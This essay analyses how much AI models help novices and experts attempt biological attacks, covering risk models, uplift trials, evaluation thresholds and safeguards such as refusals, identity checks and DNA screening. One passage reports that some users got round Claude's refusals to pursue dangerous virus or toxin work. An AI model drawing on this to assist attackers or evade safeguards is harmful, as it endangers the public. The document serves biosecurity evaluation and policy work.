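| People without a science degree | 0.02% | 0.18% | 7% |

The last column shows the risk if Amodei's fear came literally true and everybody had a PhD's chance of success. It would then no longer matter who the willing people are, so all three rows reach the same risk. The risk rises about 44-fold in the first row and about 400-fold in the last, where the protection Amodei describes was largest.

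In the main AI scenario, where the improvement is more modest, the risk rises about tenfold if experts are the least willing, and only about fourfold if they are the most willing. But the absolute increase is larger when experts are the most willing, at 0.53 percentage points compared with 0.16. For the same number of attempts, the risk is lower both with and without AI when experts are the least willing.

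AI would have to raise novices' chances of success by a large factor to reach the last column. In Righetti's model, a science graduate would need about a fiftyfold improvement to match a PhD. Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Newer models are more capable, but one that crosses a novice-uplift threshold doesn't necessarily make novices as capable as experts.

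### Many weak actors and a few powerful ones

Education is only one way to rank potential attackers. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a single scale of power, which runs from amateur biologists to governments. Their model has four parts:

1. Actors follow a power law, so weak ones are far more numerous than powerful ones.
2. An actor must complete a chain of steps, and failure at any step ends the project.
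3. The chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for very weak actors, rises as power increases, and levels off near 100 per cent. One number sets the step's difficulty, or how much power it takes, and another sets how sharply the chance rises.
4. The chances at the separate steps multiply to give an actor's overall chance of success. Combining this with the number of actors at each level of power shows who is most likely to be responsible for an event.

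The table illustrates the result with invented figures. One million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of success at each step, and 100 powerful actors each have a 90 per cent chance. Each actor tries once.

| Number of steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |

When an attack takes six steps, almost every success comes from a powerful actor, even though weak actors outnumber powerful ones 10,000 to one, but weak actors account for more of the successes when it takes only four. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same general conclusion in *Who Should We Fear More*, that the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor but weaker actors can quickly overtake as the number of steps falls.

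An AI model could do a step for the attacker or make each step easier. If it raised the weak actors' chance of success from 10 to 30 per cent at each of the six steps, and the steps were independent, their expected successes would rise from 1 to 729, because tripling the chance at six steps multiplies the total by 3⁶.

The steps may also differ in difficulty, and then the hardest one is the main limit. Suppose the million weak actors each have a 90 per cent chance at five of the steps but a one-in-a-million chance at the sixth. Perfect help with the five easy steps would raise their expected number of successes only from 0.6 to 1. An AI model that helps with most of the steps may therefore add little risk if it cannot help with the hardest one.

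The table is based on the assumption that every actor attempts an attack, but governments may be less willing to try because they have more to lose from an epidemic than a person who wants to end humanity. If weak actors were 100 times as willing to attack as powerful ones, they would be the more likely source of an epidemic even with six steps. The model can show that powerful actors are more dangerous per attempt, but ranking the groups also requires an estimate of how often each would try.

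### Montague's reply

Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) that testing and refining a new organism that could cause a global catastrophe is so difficult that weak actors hardly matter. Whether such an organism spreads depends mostly on the people and surroundings it meets, so a designer cannot calculate this from its genes. The designer would have to test how it spreads and revise the design many times.

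He estimates that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He thinks better AI would not help much, because the testing requires real-world data that only a deliberate, well-resourced programme could collect. He considers small ideological organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo the most relevant threat, because governments have easier ways to wage war and lone attackers have too few resources.

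Montague describes Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that weak actors collectively represent "the bulk of the danger". They are more cautious in their published summary, where they identify powerful actors as the most likely source of danger until the number of steps falls. Their finding about the hardest step also supports his reasoning, and he notes that they warned that one very difficult step could change the conclusion. His reply is better read as a claim about which numbers to put into their model than as a refutation of it.

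Montague offers no measurements for his estimate of the difficulty. An attacker might also skip the testing, though Montague expects an untested new organism to spread poorly or not at all. Righetti allows for such failures by giving a released virus only a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic. If Montague's reasoning applied to every virus in the GovAI model, that chance should be far lower, and helping novices in the laboratory would add much less risk.

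But Montague's argument is about new organisms and global catastrophes, while the GovAI model mainly covers known viruses and counts far smaller outbreaks. He accepts that known diseases can be dangerous, although doctors' existing knowledge, tests and vaccines would limit the harm. His argument is therefore strongest against the fear that a loner will design a new plague, and weaker against the threats from known weapons that the novice thresholds cover.

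He concludes that governments should rely less on restricting access to biological tools and more on intelligence work, because a large testing programme would leave traces. That advice depends on weak actors being harmless. If Righetti is even roughly right about science graduates, intelligence agencies would also have to find small projects that leave few traces.

### Whether to watch novices or experts

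Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to build a weapon than an untrained person who wanted to cause harm. This compares two individuals, so novices could still be more dangerous as a group because there are more of them.

The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because of technical limits, and that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Righetti studies lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today and so have more to gain from AI.

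Another argument for watching experts is that doing so may give earlier warning. Someone with years of training may need help with only one or two problems, while a novice needs help with nearly all of them. By the time a model can guide a novice through the whole process, it may have been able to solve the trained person's remaining problems for months or years. On this view, a developer that waits for evidence of novice uplift will learn about the danger too late.

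By Righetti's numbers, if AI doubled the PhDs' laboratory success rate and helped nobody else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent, but a test restricted to novices would find no change. If experts were the least willing group, as in the last row of the earlier table, the same help would raise the risk by only about 1 per cent. Expert uplift would then still be a useful warning, but not a large danger in itself.

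Early evidence from testing fits this order. Transformer reports that in exercises with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but often confused novices. The models gave too little detail, showed poor strategic judgement and agreed too readily with the user. An expert could notice and ignore a bad suggestion, but a novice might spend weeks following it.

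Experts will not necessarily benefit from AI before novices do. A model's clear explanations of standard methods could help novices a great deal but add nothing to what experts already know. Experts are most likely to benefit first when the model's advice is useful but unreliable. As models make fewer mistakes, the delay before novices benefit too could become much shorter.

Many people fall between the two extremes. A biology graduate who is good at using AI may need much less help than an engineer, although both fit the usual definition of a novice. Righetti groups them together and gives them the same average chance of success. AI might first help the best-prepared novices, while the average novice still fails.

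### Language models and biological design tools

The kind of AI also affects who benefits. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and answer questions in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data, and scientists use them to predict the structure of proteins or design new ones. In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink associated language models with spreading existing skills to more people, and design tools with raising the limit of what the most skilled can do.

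In the GovAI model, wider access raises novices' success rate, and perhaps the number who try. A better design tool could instead make a released virus more likely to cause an epidemic, or make the epidemic deadlier. If a tool had the same effect as Righetti's virus-discovery scenario, the expected deaths from each successful release would be six times as high.

If PhDs were the only people who could use the tool, its effect would depend almost entirely on how willing they were to attack. With Righetti's willingness rates, total expected deaths would rise nearly fivefold, because PhDs account for most of the baseline risk. With the pattern reversed, expected deaths would rise by only about 5 per cent. Someone who thinks experts rarely have the motive therefore has less reason to worry about tools that only experts can use.

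In early 2026, design tools were still hard for non-specialists to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and struggled to understand the results. The biosecurity experts she spoke to doubted that even the world's best virologists could use existing models to create a new pathogen tailored for mass killing.

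That separation may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to choose and run specialised biological tools for their users, then explain the results in plain language. Most design tools lack safeguards and are open source, so their makers cannot withdraw them once people have copies. Transformer also cites a finding by the centre and RAND that tools with more potential for misuse are no less openly available than others.

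Amodei expects language models to have both effects, helping loners to kill and experts to kill on a larger scale. An agent that could operate design tools reliably would also make the harm a user could cause depend less on their training. The sixfold increase in deaths per release in the example above would then apply to novices as well as PhDs, in addition to any improvement in the novices' chance of making a virus.

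## What uplift trials measure and what they leave out

An uplift trial is the most direct way to find out how much AI helps a novice. Researchers recruit volunteers and give them all the same task and access to the internet, but only a randomly chosen half can also use AI. The task is harmless but requires some of the skills needed to make a weapon. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise similar, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

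An uplift trial estimates success rates with and without AI. It cannot measure whether AI leads more people to try, because everyone in the trial has already agreed to. If 77 people join the AI group, the trial contains 77 attempts with AI, whether or not the same AI would lead anyone outside the trial to start a project. A trial with 10,000 volunteers would estimate the success rates more precisely but would not show how many people would want to attack.

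### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Most of the 153 volunteers were undergraduates, about half came from biological fields, and nobody had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers gave them goals but no methods, and left them to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

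The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The table combines that result with the rounded figures for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
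| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. It suggests that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95 per cent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86 per cent probability that AI helps at all. This is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers had not committed to the analysis in advance.

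People with AI also got further before failing. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and more of them began the tasks. The number who began is the closest the trial comes to measuring attempts. But these were paid volunteers choosing among harmless exercises, so their willingness to begin one is very weak evidence about who would begin an attack.

The AI group's opinion of its models fell during the study, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' chats in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so the volunteers' clumsiness was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) against relying on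 inexperience for protection at all, because they think the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills.

### A small pilot, and no repeat yet

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, five of them with help from OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group would occur by chance about one time in four.

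The results after a second attempt are unclear. Romero-Severson and colleagues report four successes with AI and three without, but they also write that only one more person in the internet group succeeded the second time, which would bring that group's total to two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the internet group had some of the guidance that AI might have provided. The results are consistent with AI helping novices, but the pilot is far too small to measure how much.

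No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relies on the 153-person trial for its evidence about hands-on work. It contrasts that trial with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

Uplift evidence is often old by the time anyone uses it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a summary of an expert meeting, one participant notes that research shaping policy in 2025 came out in 2024 and tested models from 2022. Righetti, who was a senior author of the Active Site trial and wrote the GovAI model, wants a new trial about every six months. In a 2026 essay for METR, which tests AI models, he writes that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took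 four people more than a year, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

### What the null result can exclude

AI may still have had an effect even though the trial found no significant difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and they recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. So few participants succeeded that one or two lucky ones could change the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17 per cent.

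The result is evidence against a very large effect. A standard calculation from the raw counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the success rate, from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The trial in Righetti's main AI scenario requires a rise of 10 points with a virus harder to make, so the mid-2025 models would probably have failed it.

A much smaller effect could still matter. If AI enabled one extra novice in 200 to do the laboratory work, there would be a 68 per cent chance that a group of 77 contained no such person. But Righetti's 20 million science graduates would include 100,000 of them, in addition to the 200,000 who he thinks could already do the work.

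The trial also provides little evidence about models that developers treat as above their thresholds for helping novices. The AI group did not get GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI treats as High capability, until day 28 of the 39-day trial.

### How the volunteers differ from attackers

A real attacker would work in very different conditions from those in a trial. Some of the differences distort the success rate, and some distort the measured uplift, which is the gap between the two groups.

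| Condition in the Active Site trial | Measured success rate | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay and a bonus | Too high, because fewer people give up | Too low if AI would also keep unpaid people going |
| Safety supervision and prompt test results | Too high | Too low if AI could have found the same mistakes |
| A working laboratory with materials supplied | Too high | Too low if AI would help to obtain these, otherwise little changed as a ratio |
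| No need for secrecy or fear of arrest | Too high | Unclear |
| Eight weeks to finish | Too low | Too high if AI mainly saves time, too low if people need longer to learn to use it |
| Separate, simplified tasks | Too high | Unclear |
| No help from other people, and no work at home | Too low | Too high if AI replaces a human adviser |
| AI without safety filters | Too high in the AI group | Too high for anyone who cannot get round the filters |

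The trial probably overstates how often a lone novice would succeed in eight weeks. Its volunteers attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, while Righetti expects most real plotters to give up within three months. But a determined attacker could carry on for a year, and the trial's 156 hours is not long to learn the skills needed.

A trial can overstate how often attackers would succeed and still correctly measure the ratio of success with AI to success without it. Suppose AI doubles success in the laboratory from 5 to 10 per cent, and 26 per cent of those who succeed would also overcome every other obstacle, as Righetti assumes for graduates. Overall success then rises from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. It still doubles, but the gain is 1.3 percentage points instead of 5. A developer who applies the trial's percentage-point gain to attackers will therefore exaggerate the danger, unless AI also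 helps with the other obstacles.

Righetti writes in his METR essay that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. One reason they might underestimate it is that many people are slow to learn what a model can do. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more, or who uploaded more images, did better at growing cells.

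### From a success rate to a risk

Forecasting attacks would require a guess about the number of attempts even if the estimate of uplift were perfect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of a wet lab uplift trial. They also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage.

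The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were the least accurate, expecting 30 and 40 per cent. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The group's median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 per cent of the internet group. That fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the risk from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, slightly more than double. If novices caused every outbreak and made the same number of attempts, the risk should have risen fivefold. The forecasters may have thought that most of the risk came from experts or from laboratory accidents, which their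 definition included. Some may also have expected more attempts. They were not asked to separate these assumptions, so the same estimate could reflect many different views about people's willingness to attack.

### Scoring plans instead of laboratory work

Laboratory trials cover only part of an attack, and nobody could ethically run a trial of a complete one. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied written plans instead in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The team, which included researchers from Amazon and the terrorism specialist Gary Ackerman, asked 527 people to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans, but the study didn't test whether participants could carry them out.

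The participants had little relevant training. For biology, they had to have taken at least one college course in the field but not finished a degree in it. They were therefore less qualified than many people who meet Anthropic's definition of a novice. One group planned without AI, a second planned with it, and a third wrote a plan without AI on the first day and used AI to improve it on the second. The framework can distinguish AI that helps people write a plan from AI that helps them correct one.

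Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage and its chance of success. Gupta and colleagues count an improvement as "material uplift" if it is statistically significant and covers at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. They add three further tests:

- Experts must rate at least 10 per cent of the sampled conversations as equal to teaching by a specialist.
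- The model must give interactive technical instruction for more than 70 per cent of the plans.
- The average estimated chance of success must exceed the rate that real plotters have achieved.

A model crosses the threshold for a type of weapon only if it meets all the criteria. Amazon's unreleased model crossed it only for radiological weapons, and it showed the least uplift in biology. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer met the criteria after further safety training and changes to its filters.

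The framework assumes that someone has already decided to attack. Each participant received a character whose life story, motive, target and weapon were already set, and had only to plan the rest. This is reasonable for measuring capability, but a model could score far above the threshold without leading any more people to attack.

The comparison with real plotters does use data about attempts, so the flaws in those data affect it too. Gupta and colleagues found 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 23 of them, or 26 per cent, which is the framework's threshold for delivery. None caused 100 casualties, but four caused at least ten, so the framework uses 4 per cent as its threshold for mass casualties. The AI-assisted biological plans scored below both thresholds, at 7 per cent for delivery and 2.6 per cent for mass casualties.

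If the database missed many failed plots, as Righetti suspects, both bars are too high. With about 330 plots instead of 89 and the same number of successes, the bars would fall to 7 and 1.2 per cent. The same plans would then roughly meet the first bar and exceed the second, though they would still not count as material uplift. But whether a model passes this part of the test could depend on how many failed plots the police recorded.

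### Arrests and foiled plots

Arrests are the most natural evidence of attempts, because an investigation can uncover purchases, notes and statements of intent. But the total number of plots is unknown, since some are never found. If police uncovered one plot in ten last year and one in five this year, arrests would double even if the number of attempts stayed the same. A new interest in AI among police could have this effect by prompting them to search suspects' chat histories.

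The count also depends on how much evidence of intent the compilers require. Gupta and colleagues leave out "protoplots", such as a case where police found only a laptop with information about dangerous pathogens. They also leave out people who had a weapon but apparently meant only to threaten others. Righetti's figure of 130 biological cases, which seems to come from the same database, is almost 50% higher than theirs. A researcher who used the wider definition before a model's release and the narrower one afterwards would record a fall of nearly a third even if the number of cases had not changed.

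Even when someone seems to intend an attack, it may be hard to tell whether AI contributed to that intent. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, describes an alleged plot in India whose members used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them, and nothing in the account suggests that they formed the plan because of AI.

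### Developers' reports and flagged conversations

AI companies see much more than the police do, because they have records of what people ask. Digi24 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some found ways round Claude's restrictions after it refused them. Enikos, reporting in Greek on a *New York Times* analysis, adds that some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories.

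To calculate a rate from these five cases, Anthropic would have to publish how many people used Claude for biology, how many conversations it examined, and what share of dangerous ones it expects to catch. Even then, the rate would leave out people who use rival models or run open models on their own computers. The five cases also may not all be attempted attacks. One involved experiments that might help a bird flu virus spread among mammals, and legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. Evading a restriction looks suspicious, but a scientist might also do it out of impatience.

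According to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), Anthropic has also acknowledged that people asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. A company could count such conversations automatically, but most of those it flagged would probably be innocent. As a made-up example, suppose a model has 10 million conversations about biology a month, ten of them with people planning an attack. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 1,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

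The trials show how a raw count of flagged messages could mislead. Gupta and colleagues' participants had 6,829 conversations with a model about planning mass-casualty attacks, none of which was a sign of a real plot. One person can also send many messages. At the Active Site trial's average of 23 prompts a day, someone who attended 37 sessions would have sent about 850. A rise in flagged messages might therefore come from more plotters, more students, a stricter filter or a few very busy users.

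Counting people who return to the same dangerous project for at least a month would be closer to the GovAI definition of an attempt. But the count would still include doctoral students and novelists, and it would miss anyone who split the work across several accounts or companies.

### Government intelligence

Intelligence agencies are better placed to judge intent because they can combine a suspect's chats with their purchases, travel and contacts, but they publish very little of what they find. Digi24 reports that Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, recently warned that AI could make biological weapons easier for terrorists to obtain, but the report doesn't say how many plots there were. Agencies also tend to watch people who already have links to extremists. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many people the agencies watched, how they chose them,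 and how many lone attackers they had no reason to notice.

Companies and governments could estimate the number of plotters by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts. If a company had flagged 50,000 accounts and investigators found two plotters among 1,000 chosen at random, the best estimate would be 100 plotters among all the flagged accounts, with a 95 per cent range from about 12 to 360. Investigators could detect a large rise in attempts by repeating this after a much more capable model came out, if the rules for flagging stayed the same. But each round would mean investigating about 998 people with no such plans, and a rise from two plotters one year to four the next could easily be chance.

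## What each assumption implies for the threshold and the safeguards

A developer can test how much its model helps novices, but has to decide how to respond without knowing how many novices would attack. The table shows how much this matters by changing one number in the GovAI model, the willingness of novices (science graduates and people without a science degree) to attack. The willingness of biology PhDs stays at Righetti's central value. The AI column uses the success rates from his main scenario, in which a trial has found that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of graduates to make a virus. Willingness is the same with and without AI, so AI adds no attackers.

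| Novices' willingness | Yearly chance of an epidemic before AI | With AI | Extra expected deaths a year | Share of the rise from PhDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the central value | 0.125% | 0.29% | 4,000 | 75% |
| Central value | 0.16% | 0.69% | 13,000 | 23% |
| Ten times the central value | 0.54% | 4.7% | 104,000 | 3% |

For science graduates, the top and bottom rows are the ends of Righetti's 90 per cent range, so someone who accepts his evidence could believe any of the three rows. With the same trial result, expected deaths rise 26 times as much in the bottom row as in the top one. If novices are rarely willing to attack, most of the added danger comes from PhDs, whom the trial did not test.

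To compare thresholds under different assumptions, suppose a developer will not accept a model that adds more than 1,000 expected deaths a year through lone attackers. This limit is invented, and a stricter one would lower all the trigger points below.

### If novices are willing and their number is fixed

In this case the existing thresholds cover the right people. An evaluator should test a broad sample of novices, because the risk from them rises in proportion to their average success rate. At the central willingness, each percentage point of laboratory success among science graduates adds about 780 expected deaths a year, so a rise of 1.3 points, from 1 to 2.3 per cent, would reach the limit. The rise needed would be 13 points if willingness were a tenth as high, and 0.13 points if it were ten times as high.

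A trial would need more than 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 1.3 percentage points, and Active Site's trial had about 75. Detecting a rise of 13 points would take fewer than 100 per group, but detecting 0.13 points would take about 100,000. The more willing novices are, the smaller the uplift that matters and the harder it is to measure. A developer who waits for a clear result from a laboratory trial will therefore act too late unless novices are very unwilling.

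Computer-based tests, by contrast, probably overstate what novices can do with AI. In a study by Scale Labs, the research arm of a company that supplies AI training data, non-experts with AI outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks of complex biosecurity tasks. Yet Hong and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of novices who could complete the laboratory work. A developer who relies on benchmarks will probably restrict a model before novices can do much with it. This would hinder students and scientists, but it is the safer mistake while people's willingness to attack is so uncertain.

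The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues seem to have assumed a nearly fixed number of attempts. They imagined repeats of the Active Site trial in which 5, 25 or 50 per cent of the AI group succeeded, and their median estimates of the yearly outbreak risk were 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. These points lie almost on a straight line, as they would if the number of attempts were fixed. If more people tried as success became more likely, the line would curve upwards.

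Extending the line back to zero success by novices leaves a risk of about 0.2 per cent from other sources. But the estimates are medians from people with very different views, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

### If more novices try as success rises

A smaller uplift reaches the limit if it also attracts new attackers. The next table gives the rise in graduates' laboratory success, in percentage points, that would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's main scenario implies an elasticity of 0.29, and an elasticity of 1 is slightly above the estimate from airline hijackings.

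| Graduates' willingness today, per million a year | Fixed number of attempts | Elasticity of 0.29 | Elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 13 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The elasticity affects the trigger less than present willingness does. At the central value, assuming a strong response instead of none lowers the trigger from 1.3 points to 0.5, while a tenfold error about willingness changes it tenfold. The elasticity matters most in the top row, because success must rise nearly fourteenfold to reach the limit there, and that would draw in many more people. Someone who dismisses the risk because few novices are willing today is therefore relying heavily on the assumption that few more would become willing.

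Evaluators should still test novices, but they should also ask them to estimate their own chances of success, because false confidence can lead people to attempt attacks even when a model hardly improves anyone's work. Some of those people might still be trying when a better model comes out.

If uplift leads more people to attempt attacks, a novice threshold will tend to be reached too late, because a trial measures the rise in success but not the rise in attempts. New attackers may also take a while to appear, so a year without more attempts after a release would be weak evidence about how many will eventually try.

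### If the few willing people are already skilled

A developer can learn almost nothing about this case from a trial with undergraduates. It should instead test biologists with PhDs, preferably on problems outside their own speciality.

In the GovAI model, PhDs start with a laboratory success rate of 20 per cent, and each additional percentage point adds about 150 expected deaths a year. A rise to about 27 per cent would reach the limit. That is an increase of a third, whereas graduates would have to more than double their success rate to add the same number of deaths. A trial would need more than 600 PhDs in each group to detect the rise from 20 to 27 per cent. The rise needed to reach the limit is also very uncertain, ranging from less than one percentage point to 66 across Righetti's range for PhDs' willingness.

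The trigger also depends on how good skilled attackers are at choosing a virus. Righetti gives every release the same 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, but his reviewers thought the chance varied with the attacker's training. If a virus released by someone with a PhD were twice as likely to cause an epidemic as he assumes, a rise of 3.3 points would be enough to reach the trigger.

A threshold based on uplift to novices would be reached too late if AI helped PhDs first. It could also trigger safeguards that restrict the wrong people. If a later model raised graduates' success from 1 to 11 per cent and no graduate wanted to attack, the developer would refuse questions from millions of students without preventing any attacks.

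*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises safety frameworks for often leaving unclear whether the assumed user is a novice or an expert. It warns that an organisation may underestimate the risk if its tests don't properly account for expert attackers. The paper is mainly about cyberattacks but applies the point to biological weapons too.

The biological thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic describe the user but seem to leave a gap. The lower level covers novices and known weapons, and the higher one covers novel weapons. A model that helped a trained virologist make a known virus does not clearly fit either. Google's level might cover that virologist, because Google classifies attackers by their resources. The evaluation by Gupta and colleagues would not detect this kind of help, because they deliberately excluded people with medium or high skill.

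### If the few willing people are unskilled but persistent

Righetti's persistence estimates imply that a science graduate starts an attempt lasting at least a year only about once every 21 years. He calculates that those who persist for at least six months account for 85 per cent of graduates' successes in the laboratory.

If AI helped only those who worked for a year, their chance of making a virus would have to rise from 7 to about 23 per cent to reach the limit, whereas a rise of 1.3 points would be enough if AI helped everyone who started. A trial with fewer than 100 people per group could detect the larger rise, but the researchers would have to keep them working for a year, and the model would be out of date by the end. It would be quicker to recruit novices who have already finished a long and frustrating project, or to extend a short trial for the participants who are still making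 progress.

A threshold based on a short trial is reached too early if AI mainly saves time, and too late if AI solves problems that don't arise until the sixth month of a project.

Righetti concludes from the same figures that AI would probably have to make novices succeed within three to six months to have a large effect, which he describes as a comparatively high capability threshold. This threshold is reasonable for the average plotter, but a slower and less reliable assistant could be enough for the few people who never give up, because they have time to find out which of its suggestions are wrong.

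### Stopping casual and determined users

Refusals work best against people who are not very committed. In a hypothetical case, 100 casual plotters each have a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and five determined ones each have a 10 per cent chance. If refusals deter 90 per cent of the casual group and 10 per cent of the determined group, the number of attempts falls by 86 per cent, from 105 to 14.5, but the expected number of successful attacks falls by only 23 per cent, from 0.6 to 0.46. A company that judged its refusals by how many people stopped asking would greatly overestimate how well they worked.

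Identity checks raise a different problem, because they usually sort people by profession. If safeguards denied AI's help to all novices but left it available to biology PhDs, the share of the added risk that they removed would depend on the novices' willingness:

- 97 per cent at ten times the central value
- 77 per cent at the central value
- 25 per cent at a tenth of it

OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it limits GPT-Rosalind-6, which refuses fewer biological questions, to approved organisations. This restriction makes sense if the danger comes from novices. If it comes from people like the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins, the checks could give the dangerous person better access than everyone else. The developer would then need to keep monitoring approved users for work that does not match their stated project.

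*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the companies' thresholds specify what developers must do as capability rises, but include little about who may obtain that capability. It proposes using the same thresholds and evaluations to assign users to access tiers. This would make the rules on access more explicit, but a tier based on qualifications would still measure skill, not intent.

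If people decide whether to attempt an attack based on their perceived odds of success, strict safeguards that are well known also deter attempts. Visible metal detectors seem to have deterred would-be hijackers, and someone who expects every AI company to refuse and report them may never begin. Publicity should have less effect on people who would try at almost any odds.

Determined people can also switch to other tools, such as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or account checks. Suppose a protected model would raise a novice's laboratory success rate by 10 percentage points and the best open-weight model would raise it by 6. Perfect safeguards on the protected model would remove all 10 points of uplift for a user who gives up after a refusal, but only 4 for a user who switches. If open-weight models later catch up, the safeguards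 will only have delayed the determined user.

Some protections do not depend on which model the attacker used. The Belfer Center at Harvard University recommends that the United States require companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA and RNA above a minimum length, verify their customers, and report failed legitimacy checks. These rules could stop a plotter who used an open-weight model or no AI at all. They might also catch some skilled insiders, although insiders could give a more convincing reason for an order.

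Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared biosecurity to Swiss cheese, where each layer has holes but few people get through them all. If refusals stop half of plotters and screening stops half of the rest, a quarter get through, and removing either layer would double that. This assumes that the layers are independent. A persistent plotter who has learned to get past one layer may be better than average at getting past the next, so the combination will probably protect less well against persistent plotters than against others.

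### When failed plots give warning

Unlike a higher success rate, more attempts would mean more failures, some of which the police would notice. In the GovAI model, there are now about 325 failed attempts for every successful release. There would be about 76 with the success rates from the main AI scenario and no new attackers, or about 91 if novices' attempts also doubled.

Only some of these failures would give a warning. Righetti cites one study in which 26 per cent of lone attackers revealed specific intentions and another in which 21 per cent shared some details of their plans. A third study found that 76 per cent leaked something. These studies cover lone attackers in general, and somebody spending months in a private laboratory might be more careful or have more chances to reveal something by mistake.

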